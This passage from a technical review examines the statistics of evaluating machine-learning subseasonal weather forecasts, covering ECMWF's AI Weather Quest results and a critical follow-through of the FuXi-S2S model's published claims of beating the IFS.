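$$p_i \le \frac{i}{N}\,\alpha_{\text{FDR}}$$

In the false discovery rate method, p-values are ranked from smallest to largest, and each one's limit is the chosen rate times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that does not exceed its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones. Suppose five regions have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.40, and the chosen rate is 5 percent. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three regions pass. The fourth fails, though it would have passed a single test at the 5 percent level. For maps with strong correlation between neighbouring points, Wilks advises setting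 the rate at about twice the intended significance level, because the method is otherwise too strict.

Schutte and colleagues show that this correction can mislead if researchers choose the region after seeing the map. They tested whether sudden stratospheric warmings lead to colder surface weather. When they applied the correction to most of the Northern Hemisphere, a point needed a p-value below about 0.009 to count as significant. When they applied it only to northern Europe, where the cooling was widespread, the limit was about ten times as high, and more points passed than with no correction. They advise choosing the region in advance and, if the question is about the whole region, testing its average once.

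The share of grid cells where a model improves is not a significance test. Guan and colleagues report improvement in 98 percent of cells for rainfall over nine years. This is convincing because even a few dozen independent regions would almost never agree so closely by chance. An improvement in 60 percent of cells over one season would mean little, because with 30 independent regions it would correspond to 18 wins and 12 losses, which could easily happen by chance.

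### Picking the best of many models

Quoting the winning score from a competition has the same problem as reporting the best of several versions of one model, but with many more candidates. Talib and colleagues counted 74 named models in the first two seasons of ECMWF's competition, and 39 of them forecast every variable throughout at least one season.

Suppose all 39 models were exactly as good as the IFS and each ran for 26 weeks. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.05, a model's average lead over the IFS would have a standard error of about 0.01. About half of the variance in that lead would come from chance variation in the IFS's scores, which affects all the comparisons equally. The best of the 39 would still finish about 0.015 ahead on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one model appeared significantly better than the IFS would be 63 percent.

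The real models differ in skill, so the winner is probably better than average, but its score still overstates its future performance. An ordinary paired test between the winner and the IFS does not correct for this, because it is designed for a model chosen before the season.

The evaluator can account for having picked the best of several models by repeating that choice in the bootstrap. The evaluator first shifts each model's score differences from the IFS so that they average zero, then repeatedly resamples the weeks, using the same weeks for every model, and records the largest lead each time. The winner's actual lead is significant if it exceeds 95 percent of these largest leads. A simpler check is to choose the winner from one season and report its score from the next, provided that its developers have not changed the model in between.

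## What real-time competition has shown

From June to October 2021, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) ran a prize challenge in which teams used machine learning to forecast temperature and precipitation three to six weeks ahead. The aim was to improve on the best dynamical models, with ECMWF's bias-corrected operational forecast as the benchmark. The teams forecast the weather of 2020, which was already on record, so in principle they could have tuned their models to the observations.

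Teams in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest have submitted forecasts every week since 14 August 2025. They forecast weather that has not happened yet, so their models cannot have been trained or tuned on the outcomes. More than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part in the first year, according to ECMWF (2026).

### How the competition works

Each round starts on a Thursday. Teams forecast average temperature, average sea-level pressure and total precipitation for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, which the competition calls weeks 3 and 4. They give the probability of each quintile category in each grid cell. ECMWF sets the category boundaries from the previous 20 years of ERA5 and scores the forecasts against ERA5T, the preliminary version of ERA5. It publishes the scores on day 37.

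The year has four periods of 13 weeks. To appear in a period's final ranking, a team has to submit a forecast from the same model every week. Each team may enter up to three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one.

The leaderboards also include several dynamical models, which ECMWF debiases with model quintiles, and the dynamical multi-model mean, which averages six of them. The competition uses the ordinary RPSS, which is not adjusted for ensemble size. In tests by Talib and colleagues, the Korean and Japanese models beat climatology on temperature and pressure only after such an adjustment, although Talib and colleagues described the competition's score at the launch as independent of the number of members.

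The effect is large for benchmarks with small ensembles. ECMWF lists 101 members for the IFS but only 15 for the Japanese model. If the underlying skill is 0.05, estimating probabilities by counting members lowers RPSS by about 0.06 with 15 members and about 0.01 with 101. Beating the Japanese benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a better model. The IFS and the multi-model mean are much harder to beat.

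### Autumn and winter

The first two periods covered September to November 2025 and December 2025 to February 2026.

| | Autumn 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams taking part | 35 | 37 |
| Models entered | 60 | 66 |
| Teams with a complete set of forecasts | 13 | 18 |
| Teams above climatology at both lead times | 5 | 7 |
| First place, weeks 3 and 4 | MicroEnsemble | MicroEnsemble |

MicroEnsemble is a team from Microsoft and several universities, and its best model is MicroDuet, which post-processes IFS forecasts. In autumn, MicroDuet came first for every variable at both lead times. Its lead was clearest for precipitation, where the debiased models of all six forecasting centres scored below climatology and the multi-model mean scored above it. Guan and colleagues give MicroDuet's precipitation scores as 0.06 to 0.07, twice those of the multi-model mean in week 3 and three times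 in week 4.

In winter, MicroDuet again had the highest average score at both lead times. It was also the only entry to beat the multi-model mean, an average of physics-based forecasts, on all three variables. That average was therefore a strong benchmark for machine-learning systems.

LP, a team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, placed second in week 3. Its presentation at ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (DJF is December to February) gives winter scores for its model, LPM, and for the IFS. The last column of the table is the average of the other three.

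| Model and lead time | Temperature | Pressure | Precipitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, week 3 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| LPM, week 3 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| IFS, week 4 | 0.036 | 0.020 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| LPM, week 4 | 0.057 | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.035 |

ECMWF (2026) reports that MicroEnsemble finished "just above" LP, so MicroDuet's average score in week 3 was probably a little over 0.067, or about one and a half times that of the IFS. MicroEnsemble says on its *AI Weather Quest* page that MicroDuet "doubles" the skill of the debiased IFS. That may be true of week 4 or of the autumn, but it looks too high for week 3 of this winter.

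ECMWF's own team, AIFS, had the best purely data-driven model. It came third in week 3 and fourth in week 4, behind LP both times, so its best averages were below 0.067 and 0.035, respectively.

The best hybrid over the two periods was FengshunHybrid, from CMAandFDU, a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University that came second in autumn. The team also entered FengshunAdjust, which combines three data-driven models. FengshunHybrid adds the ECMWF forecast to FengshunAdjust, so comparing the two shows what that forecast contributed. According to the team's slides in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (September, October and November), the hybrid did better in week 3 and FengshunAdjust did better in week 4. One season is too short to establish this pattern, but it would make sense if the ECMWF forecast loses its useful information by week 4 and mostly adds noise.

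At the same webinar, ECMWF reported that the average of the AI models outscored the average of the dynamical models for every variable and lead time. But because the competition's AI category includes post-processed dynamical forecasts, this result does not show that data-driven models beat physics-based ones.

One team's results show how badly a data-driven model can do when it isn't adapted to subseasonal forecasting. Fahamu, from a regional climate centre in Kenya, ran ECMWF's open medium-range ensemble model out to four weeks on rented processors, for about \$0.92 a member. In the autumn weeks the team reported, its week-3 precipitation scores were between −1.0 and −1.5, far below climatology. In one of those weeks it scored 0.20 on pressure and about zero on temperature, but its precipitation score lowered the average to −0.27, which shows that a single variable can decide a team's place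 in the overall ranking.

### Which systems significantly beat the IFS

Talib and colleagues compared the weekly scores of the best model of each type with those of the IFS over the first 26 weeks. MicroDuet was significantly better for all three variables at both lead times. The best data-driven model (AIFShera, from ECMWF's team) and the best hybrid model were reliably better only for precipitation.

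The caption to ECMWF's chart can be read as saying that each week had its own significance test. But Guan and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the ECMWF analysis, describe a Wilcoxon test across the 26 weeks, and the winter webinar slides also describe the marked results as "significant across all weeks". The test therefore most likely paired each model's global score with the IFS's score for the same week, giving 26 pairs for each variable and lead time.

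A separate test for each week would have needed other pairs, such as the scores in neighbouring grid cells. Those cells share the same weather, which makes very small differences look significant. A test on 26 weekly pairs is much harder to pass. The ranks add up to 351, and to pass, a model needs the ranks of the weeks it lost to add up to no more than 98.

MicroDuet passed six such tests, but they were not independent because the two lead times cover mostly the same weeks. ECMWF also chose MicroDuet for the comparison because it had the best scores, and choosing a model this way favours lucky ones. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because MicroDuet came first in two separate seasons and its correction method had already improved on the debiased IFS over nine years of past forecasts.

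The team also used earlier data to choose the forecasts that make up MicroDuet. It had two corrected forecasts, one made directly from the IFS and the other from the output of PoET, the neural network that Roberts tested. For each variable, the team tried each forecast alone and an equal mixture of the two, and kept whichever scored best in 2024. It chose the mixture for temperature, the direct correction for precipitation and the PoET version for pressure.

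The live results partly ease a concern about using PoET on large ensembles. Roberts found that its gains on nine-member ensembles disappeared when he applied it to 100 members. MicroEnsemble also applied PoET to 100 members after training it on ten-member hindcasts, yet MicroDuet, which relies entirely on the PoET version for pressure, beat the IFS on that variable. This shows that the complete system works well at that size, but not that PoET does on its own, since the later bias correction may have repaired any damage.

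AIFShera's results on temperature and pressure are inconclusive, because 26 weeks are too few to detect a small gap in either direction.

ECMWF also compared the leading models on three cold spells in January 2026, in Europe, Eurasia and North America, and AIFShera did relatively well in all three. But ECMWF picked these weeks because they turned out cold, which favours models that tend to forecast cold. Three weeks are also far too few to rank the models.

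### Why the rainfall benchmark is weak

Precipitation accounts for most of LPM's lead over the IFS. In week 3 of the winter, LPM's average was 0.023 higher, and about three quarters of that difference came from precipitation. In week 4, nearly all of LPM's lead came from precipitation.

LPM's precipitation forecast is simple. LP counts the IFS members twice, once with category boundaries from the IFS hindcasts and once with boundaries from ERA5, then takes a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities. For precipitation, LP makes no other correction and requires no training. The step took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. ECMWF has described LPM as a hybrid, but by the competition's definitions it looks more like post-processing.

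In effect, LP averaged the raw IFS forecast with the debiased one. Averaging helps because of how squared errors combine. If two forecasts give cumulative probabilities $F_{A,k}$ and $F_{B,k}$ for category boundary $k$, the RPS of their equal average is

$$\text{RPS}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\text{RPS}_A+\text{RPS}_B}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_k (F_{A,k}-F_{B,k})^2$$

The average of the two forecasts always scores at least as well as the mean of their separate scores, and the gain is larger when they disagree more. If their cumulative probabilities differ by 20 percentage points at each of the four category boundaries, averaging improves the ranked probability score (RPS) by 0.04 relative to that mean, which adds about 0.05 to the skill score (RPSS). LPM leads the IFS on precipitation by the same amount.

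The same effect helps explain why the multi-model mean beat climatology on autumn precipitation when none of its six models did. Part of the disagreement between those models is sampling error from their small ensembles, which averaging also reduces.

LPM's result in live forecasts confirms that the debiased IFS is a weak benchmark for precipitation. Processing the same IFS run differently raised the week-3 score from 0.013 to 0.065, so AIFShera's win over the official benchmark does not show that it predicts rainfall better than a well-processed IFS forecast.

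MicroDuet's lead on precipitation needs the same caution. Its significant leads on temperature and pressure are more impressive.

### ECMWF's data-driven models in live use

ECMWF's team entered several versions of its model. One of them, AIFSgaia, is AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, the version trained only on ERA5. Schloer and colleagues report its results for the 29 live weeks to mid-February 2026:

- **Temperature:** the IFS had the highest score at both lead times, with AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 next.
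- **Pressure:** the two were about equal.
- **Precipitation:** AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 was significantly better than the IFS in week 3.
- **Average of the three:** AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 was slightly ahead at both lead times, but Schloer and colleagues call the scores comparable.

The average also hides regional differences. In week 3, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 had significantly better temperature and pressure forecasts over Europe and Eurasia, and significantly worse ones over the tropical Pacific. Schloer and colleagues warn that these maps are noisy. For the maps, they also used a significance threshold of 90 percent instead of the usual 95, and they resampled weeks individually, which ignores any link between consecutive weeks.

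These results agree fairly well with those for AIFShera, but they are not independent confirmation, because the two models come from the same team and forecast almost the same weeks.

AIFS-SUBS-ERA5's narrow average lead could also come from its larger ensemble. Schloer and colleagues describe the IFS ensemble as having 51 members, while the competition's documentation lists 101. With 101 members, the IFS's disadvantage from ensemble size would shrink to about 0.005, which could still account for a very small lead.

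Twenty-nine weeks are also too few to establish a tie. If the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95 percent interval for the average gap extends about 0.018 either side of the measured value. That is about as large as the IFS's average score in week 4 of the winter, which was 0.017.

Anyone can now view forecast charts from the operational version, AIFS-SUBS, and download the trained model. ECMWF claims in its announcement of 4 December 2026 that AIFS-SUBS matches the IFS from week 2 to week 6.

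The competition supports only part of that claim. It covers days 19 to 32, so it provides no evidence about week 2 or week 6. The version that competed was AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 rather than AIFS-SUBS, and the later run of AIFS-SUBS for the same weeks did not use its operational starting data. The wider claim rests mainly on the hindcasts for 2007 to 2011, where it does not hold for tropical temperature in weeks 5 and 6.

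The announcement makes more modest claims about precipitation than the competition results might suggest. In real-time forecasts since July 2025, ECMWF found AIFS-SUBS close to the IFS about four weeks ahead. It also reports that 45 members predicted the sudden stratospheric warming of 10 November 2026 seventeen days in advance. This live case is encouraging, but a fair judgement also requires knowing how many members predicted warmings that did not occur.

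### Spring, summer and the first annual results

The third period covered March to May 2026. When the first scores appeared, CLINT, a European team, was the new leader in week 3 (ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!*). At the end of the period, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* page listed CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers presenting their work.

MicroEnsemble was not among them, but this does not mean it had fallen behind, because ECMWF may have wanted to give other teams a turn. In January, members of the competition's advisory board had warned that the webinars could become repetitive if the same teams kept appearing, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026).

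The fourth period ended in August. On 24 September, ECMWF held a webinar on the first year and invited some of the leading teams to speak. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) lists them as CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT. This suggests that MicroEnsemble remained near the top over the year, but the list does not rank the teams. The announcements for spring, summer and the full year contain no scores for the IFS and no significance tests, so they cannot show whether MicroDuet kept its lead or whether a data-driven model caught up.

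The only published test against the IFS so far appears to cover just the first 26 weeks. ECMWF planned to submit a paper on the first year by the end of 2026. Evaluators need not wait for the paper, because ECMWF scheduled the release of the last period's forecasts for 14 September. They could use the archive to extend the test to 52 weeks for any model that ran unchanged all year. With the illustrative values used earlier, this would raise the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01 from 17 percent to about 30 percent. The chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 would be about 80 percent.

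The number of models scoring above climatology rose during the year. ECMWF took this as a sign that teams were improving their models. In autumn it pointed out that three models with a steady record had kept about the same score, so the weather had not simply become easier to predict.

Much of the rise in the number of models with positive scores came from models that joined later. Among models that had taken part in at least 80 percent of the weeks, the number with positive scores stayed fairly stable (ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026)). The analysis also found periods of unusually high skill during a change in tropical Pacific temperatures and during heatwaves outside the tropics. The growing number of skilful models is therefore weak evidence that any given method improved during the year.

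### How far to trust the results

The competition rules out hindsight. All entrants also forecast the same weeks, and ECMWF scores every entry the same way. Few hindcast comparisons meet all three conditions.

ECMWF has let teams that missed a deadline for technical reasons send their forecasts by email. This leaves a small gap in the rules, because a late forecast could use newer data. Each extra day of data would add about 0.004 to temperature skill in week 3. There is no sign that any team took advantage of this, and an occasional late entry would hardly affect a 13-week score.

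The short sample is a bigger problem. The published test covers one autumn and one winter, so a model that handles those months well could look better than it is. Teams may also replace a model between periods, so a year of good results under one team's name may come from several models, none with more than 13 weeks of evidence.

Ranking a team by its best entry also inflates its score relative to the IFS, which has only one entry. If a team enters three equally good models and each score has a chance variation of 0.01, the best score would be too high by about 0.008 on average, or less if the models resemble each other.

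ECMWF sets the contest's rules, calculates the scores, supplies the main benchmark and enters its own models. It also produces ERA5T, the data used as truth, which Talib and colleagues acknowledge may favour systems built like ECMWF's. Members of other competing teams, including people from Microsoft and the China Meteorological Administration, have sat on the advisory board. These overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and the results show no obvious favouritism, since ECMWF's own models have finished behind those of other teams.

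The best safeguard is that outsiders can check the scores, because ECMWF publishes both the scoring code and the forecasts. In *Question about Dynamical_S2SDatabase RPSS Evaluation*, Liu (2025) tried to reproduce the IFS temperature score for the forecast of 6 November 2025 and got 0.125 instead of the published 0.131. After an exchange with Joshua Talib, the competition's scientific lead, Liu found that the time steps were misaligned, and the results agreed once they were corrected.

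That is only one score for one week, but it does check the benchmark. It also shows how easily a small error can enter a comparison, because a misalignment of a day or two changed the score by 0.006.

### Changes in the second year

ECMWF kept the original format through a bridge period from September to November 2026, and a new winter period began in November. The expanded competition keeps the three original variables and adds forecasts of the MJO's phase and of the number of days with tropical storms. Because the MJO is one of the main sources of subseasonal skill, testing forecasts of it directly should help to explain why a model does well or badly.

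The leaderboards will also show regional scores and label each model as data-driven, post-processing or hybrid. Regional scores should show differences like the one between Eurasia and the tropical Pacific, though they also increase the number of comparisons a model could win by chance. The labels should make it harder to mistake a corrected IFS forecast for a replacement for the IFS. Assigning them will take care, as the example of LPM shows.

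ECMWF now publishes forecasts as soon as the submission window closes, instead of after the 13-week period. Anyone can see them before the weather occurs, which makes the record easier to trust.

From the new winter period, ECMWF also plans to include an average of the data-driven models as a benchmark. This avoids judging the whole approach by whichever model happened to come first. The average should score well for the same reason that the average of the dynamical models does. However, the models in it may change as teams join and leave, so a higher score from one period to the next would not necessarily mean that the models had improved.

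ECMWF has also drafted a leaderboard warning against judging a model by a single global score. None of the announced changes adjusts the main score for ensemble size or adds a stronger IFS benchmark for precipitation. ECMWF could do both with forecasts it already has. It could publish a fair score alongside the ordinary one for every system with ensemble members, and add LP's blend of the raw and debiased IFS to the leaderboard.

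## A published claim followed through: FuXi-S2S

The best-known claim that a data-driven model beats physics-based subseasonal forecasts concerns FuXi-S2S, a model from Fudan University, the China Meteorological Administration and several partners. The team posted a preprint in December 2023, and *Nature Communications* published a revised version in 2024. In that version, *A machine learning model that outperforms conventional global subseasonal forecast models*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues report that FuXi-S2S predicted precipitation and outgoing longwave radiation better than the IFS from 2017 to 2021, and that it kept useful MJO skill for 36 days, compared with 30 for the IFS.

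### How the model works

FuXi-S2S uses daily averages of 76 variables, including sea surface temperature, on a 1.5° grid. It predicts each day from the previous two, out to day 42. An encoder compresses the weather into hidden features and estimates a probability distribution of changes to them. The model draws one change at random and adds it to the features, and a decoder converts the result into the next day's weather. Each ensemble member uses different draws. Because the distribution depends on the current weather, members can diverge more in some situations than in others.

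During training, a second encoder also sees the real next day and produces its own distribution. At each step, training minimizes

$$L = |\hat X - X| + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

where $\hat X$ is the forecast and $X$ the real weather. The term $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two encoders' distributions are, so the first encoder learns to anticipate what the second one infers from the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that this made a large difference to the MJO. With fixed random noise in place of the weather-dependent changes, skill lasted 22 days instead of 36.

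In the published abstract, the team reports 72 years of training data, which would include the test years. According to the methods section, however, they trained the model on the 67 years from 1950 to 2016 and tested it on 2017 to 2021. They describe no separate years for choosing between designs, and they compared the two kinds of noise on the test years. If they chose the design from that comparison, the test scores are slightly too favourable.

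### The original test

| | FuXi-S2S | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for 2017–2021 | run afterwards for past dates | version 47r3 hindcasts for the same dates |
| Members | 51 | 11 |
| Starting data for the atmosphere | ERA5 | ERA5 |
| Model climatology | own hindcasts, 2002–2016 | own hindcasts, 2002–2016 |

The team scored forecasts for weeks 3 to 6, where week 3 is days 15 to 21, and for two-week averages. The four main variables were precipitation, near-surface temperature, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and outgoing longwave radiation. For each, the team calculated the ensemble mean's correlation over time and the ordinary three-category RPSS. They used a Brier skill score for values in the highest tenth of the climatological range. They treated ERA5 as the truth, except that the MJO index used satellite data for outgoing longwave radiation.

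Much of this design was sound. The test years came after the training years, both models started from the same dates, and each had its own climatology. FuXi-S2S's climatology came from years in its training data, so it may not have captured all of the model's bias in later years, which would have put FuXi-S2S at a disadvantage.

FuXi-S2S had significantly higher correlation than the IFS for precipitation and outgoing longwave radiation, but not for temperature or 500 hPa height. Its RPSS was also higher in most regions. For extreme precipitation, the IFS had a negative global Brier skill score at every lead time, while FuXi-S2S had a positive one in week 3 and for both two-week averages.

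### Fifty-one members against 11

FuXi-S2S had 51 ensemble members and the IFS had 11, and the team did not use a fair score. By the rule for ensemble size, increasing a reliable model's ensemble from 11 to 51 members would raise its RPSS by 0.06 to 0.07. The advantage from ensemble size was probably somewhat smaller here, because both ensembles were overconfident and such ensembles gain less from extra members. It was still large compared with the skill of most subseasonal forecasts.

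Ensemble size alone could explain the opposite signs of the scores for extreme precipitation. A reliable 11-member ensemble needs an underlying skill above 0.083 to beat climatology, while a 51-member ensemble needs only 0.019. Two equally good models with a skill between those values would also get scores of opposite sign. This explanation would fail if the team calculated the score for the ensemble mean, as it says it did. But a mean almost never reaches the highest tenth of the range three weeks ahead, and a forecast that always ruled out such an event would score about −0.11. The positive scores therefore suggest that the team used probabilities from the members.

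The larger ensemble also raises the correlation of the ensemble mean. For the MJO, an 11-member mean with a correlation of 0.50 would reach about 0.54 with 51 members. That increase would account for about two of the six extra days if the predictable share of the variance halves every ten days, or about four if the correlation falls by only 0.01 a day near the threshold.

Chen and colleagues also ran FuXi-S2S with 101 members and found significantly higher scores than with 51, even though going from 51 to 101 members should add only about a seventh as much RPSS as going from 11 to 51. Their test therefore shows that ensemble size affects the scores, but the IFS scores in the same chart come from 11 members. In the published discussion, they say they limited FuXi-S2S to 51 members for a fair comparison with ECMWF's model. That makes sense for live forecasts, which had 51 members at the time,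 but not for the hindcasts behind the main results.

A smaller test on 2022 provides the best evidence that ensemble size does not explain all of FuXi-S2S's advantage. It compared FuXi-S2S with live IFS forecasts, using 51 members for each. FuXi-S2S did better on precipitation at every lead time, by correlation, RMSE, RPSS and Brier skill score. Its MJO forecasts remained skilful for 41 days, compared with 30 for the IFS. The 11-day gap is very uncertain because one year contains only a few MJO episodes, but the precipitation result makes the main claim more believable.

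### Detrending and the test for chance

Before scoring, the team fitted linear trends to 2002–2016 and subtracted them from the forecasts and observations for 2017–2021. This keeps long-term warming from counting as skill, but random errors in the fitted trends add noise. For a line fitted to one independent value per year with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this error is $0.30\sigma^2$ in 2017 and $0.58\sigma^2$ in 2021.

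For precipitation, this noise may have favoured FuXi-S2S. The IFS scores fell markedly when Dong and Mengaldo removed precipitation trends in *S2S-JEPA*, which follows most of the FuXi-S2S procedure. The same could have happened in the FuXi-S2S test, where the IFS trend came from 11 members a year and was therefore noisier than a trend from 51. The FuXi-S2S team did not publish precipitation scores with the trends left in, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

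To test whether FuXi-S2S's advantage could be due to chance, the team built 1,000 sets of forecasts by picking one of the two models at random for each start date. FuXi-S2S counted as significantly better if it outscored at least 97.5 percent of these sets. For a score that adds up over dates, this is equivalent to randomly flipping the sign of the difference between the two models' scores on each date, so the test accounts for some dates being easier to forecast than others.

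However, it also treats every date as independent. The start dates are three or four days apart, so neighbouring weekly averages share about half their days, and neighbouring two-week averages share about three quarters. If the score differences are correlated to the same extent, a result that just passes at the 5 percent level really has a p-value of about 0.17 for one-week averages and 0.33 for two-week averages. Only clear leads would remain significant after this correction.

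The bar charts show scores in a pale colour wherever FuXi-S2S was not significantly better, so a significant win for the IFS looks the same as a tie. The team reports no significance test for the MJO curves, so the difference between 36 and 30 days has no published margin of error. A significance test also can't correct for unequal ensemble sizes, because a larger ensemble has an advantage on every date.

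### From preprint to published paper

In the preprint, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi-S2S*, made a broader claim under a more modest title.

| | Preprint, December 2023 | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the title | "skillful" | "outperforms conventional" models |
| Main gains in the abstract | precipitation, outgoing longwave radiation, 500 hPa height | precipitation, outgoing longwave radiation |
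| IFS baseline | 11-member hindcasts, version 47r3 | the same |
| MJO skill | 36 days against 30 | the same |
| FuXi-S2S climatology | no mention of its own hindcasts | own hindcasts, 2002–2016 |
| Noise added to the starting state | yes | no |
| Test for chance | none | random mixtures of the two models |

The claim about 500 hPa height probably disappeared because FuXi-S2S's lead did not pass the new significance test. The ECMWF baseline did not change, so it cannot explain the disappearance. In both versions, FuXi-S2S was ahead for that variable in weeks 3 to 5 and behind in week 6.

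The reviewers' reports on *A machine learning model that outperforms conventional global subseasonal forecast models* show that the reviewers prompted many of the changes. One reviewer asked for significance tests, proposed the method that the team adopted, and asked whether FuXi-S2S had its own hindcast climatology. Another warned that the results might change if observed precipitation replaced ERA5, and asked about the ensemble's spread.

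The first reviewer also objected to a statement that FuXi-S2S had a consistently higher RPSS for all four variables. For precipitation in the tropics, the IFS scored higher in each week from 3 to 6, and FuXi-S2S scored higher only for two-week averages. The weekly results are strong evidence for the IFS because it had only 11 ensemble members, while FuXi-S2S had 51. The team corrected the statement. They suggest that FuXi-S2S may be better at predicting slow variations, which two-week averages emphasize, but they did not test this explanation.

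None of the three reviewers questioned the difference in ensemble size in their first reports.

To address the concern about ERA5, the team scored precipitation against the Global Precipitation Climatology Project (GPCP), which combines satellite and rain-gauge data. FuXi-S2S still did better at most lead times, but in week 3 the IFS had the higher RPSS, again with the smaller ensemble. FuXi-S2S's lead in week 3 therefore depends on using ERA5 as the truth.

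The new checks also showed that FuXi-S2S's ensemble spread was less reliable than the IFS's for precipitation, but more reliable for temperature after day 20. Its individual members lost small-scale detail as the forecast went on, while the IFS members did not.

Both versions feature the 2022 floods in Pakistan. Rainfall in the second half of August was about six standard deviations above normal. In forecasts from 21 July, FuXi-S2S predicted at least four standard deviations above normal, and the IFS predicted about two. The reviewer who had asked for significance tests suspected that the team had picked examples that favoured FuXi-S2S. The reviewer also pointed out that FuXi-S2S's forecasts jumped from one start date to the next, while the IFS forecasts moved steadily towards the observed value. One flood cannot show how often FuXi-S2S predicts extreme rainfall that does not occur.

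### A corrected IFS over the same years

Guan and colleagues compared FuXi-S2S with IFS forecasts corrected with their machine-learning method, using 51 members for each. Over 2017 to 2021, the corrected IFS scored higher for temperature, precipitation and pressure in both weeks they tested. It was better in 99 to 100 percent of grid cells for temperature, 97 to 99 percent for precipitation and 96 to 100 percent for pressure.

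The two sets of forecasts seldom had the same start dates. FuXi-S2S followed the ECMWF hindcast calendar, which repeats the same dates every year, so the weekdays shift. The live IFS forecasts always started on Mondays and Thursdays. Guan and colleagues therefore could not use a paired test. They calculated separate confidence intervals, from 514 target dates for FuXi-S2S and 522 for the corrected IFS. This made the comparison less precise, but it is unlikely to have reversed the result, because both sets of dates cover the same five years almost evenly.

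The difference in how the two models' forecasts were corrected matters more. The IFS forecasts received a learned correction that also uses recent observations, while FuXi-S2S received only quintile boundaries from its own hindcasts. In the same study, applying that simpler treatment to the IFS removed nearly all of its precipitation skill, and it may have hurt FuXi-S2S in the same way. Guan and colleagues did not apply their learned correction to FuXi-S2S or compare FuXi-S2S with the ordinary debiased IFS.

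Their result shows that a forecasting centre with access to the IFS could have produced better forecasts than FuXi-S2S for all three variables without a new weather model. It does not contradict the original claim about precipitation, because FuXi-S2S could beat the debiased IFS and still lose to a better-corrected one.

*Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events with a Multi-Sphere Coupled Probabilistic Model* (2025) also tests FuXi-S2S on 2018 to 2021, comparing it with the same team's newer data-driven model, TianXing-S2S. The paper reports that TianXing-S2S was generally better, but that the two were about equal for precipitation, pressure and upper-air height beyond 30 days. It also found FuXi-S2S's ensemble spread less reliable than TianXing-S2S's.

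### FuXi-S2S in live competition

A model called Fengshun took part in ECMWF's real-time competition. According to Schloer and colleagues, the China Meteorological Administration has reported that Fengshun is FuXi-S2S. They describe Fengshun as producing quintile probabilities directly, whereas the published FuXi-S2S produces ensemble members, so the two set-ups may differ.

Over the 29 weeks to mid-February 2026, Fengshun's average score was lower than that of the IFS and significantly lower than that of AIFS-SUBS-ERA5. It also scored lower than the IFS on temperature and pressure. On precipitation, it had the highest central estimate of the systems Schloer and colleagues compared, at both lead times, but they do not report that its lead was significant. Their comparison included the IFS and several versions of ECMWF's data-driven model, but not MicroDuet or LPM, the post-processed forecasts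 that led the competition.

The live result is free of hindsight, and ensemble size can't explain much of the lead, because even with 51 members, the IFS loses less than 0.02 in RPSS from its limited size. But the benchmark was the debiased IFS, which is weak for precipitation, so comparing Fengshun directly with LP's blend of raw and debiased IFS probabilities would be more informative.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

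The precipitation advantage has the best support. FuXi-S2S led the IFS in the original five years, in 2022 with equal ensembles, and again in live forecasts. The claim holds for global or land averages scored on ERA5 or its preliminary version, against an IFS with standard debiasing. It does not hold for weekly precipitation in the tropics, for week 3 scored on GPCP, or against the IFS with a learned correction.

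The MJO claim is plausible but much less certain. The 2022 result suggests a real advantage, but the figure of six extra days depends partly on ensemble size and has no confidence interval. The competition now includes forecasts of the MJO's phase, so the claim could be tested in real time if the team enters. The lead on outgoing longwave radiation depends mainly on the comparison with 11 members, and the competition does not score that variable.

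The broad claim in the title does not hold up. The IFS was the only physics-based model in the test, and FuXi-S2S did not significantly beat it on the correlation for temperature or 500 hPa height. FuXi-S2S had 51 ensemble members and the IFS had 11, so the tie suggests that the IFS would lead if the ensembles were the same size. Consistent with this, Fengshun finished behind the IFS in the live temperature results.

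Existing data could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. The FuXi-S2S forecasts and hindcasts are public, as are the IFS hindcasts for the same dates. An evaluator could draw 11 of the 51 FuXi-S2S members at random, leave the precipitation trends in, and score both models with a fair RPSS against ERA5 and GPCP. Scoring the IFS in raw, debiased and blended form would show how much of FuXi-S2S's precipitation lead comes from how the IFS forecasts were processed.
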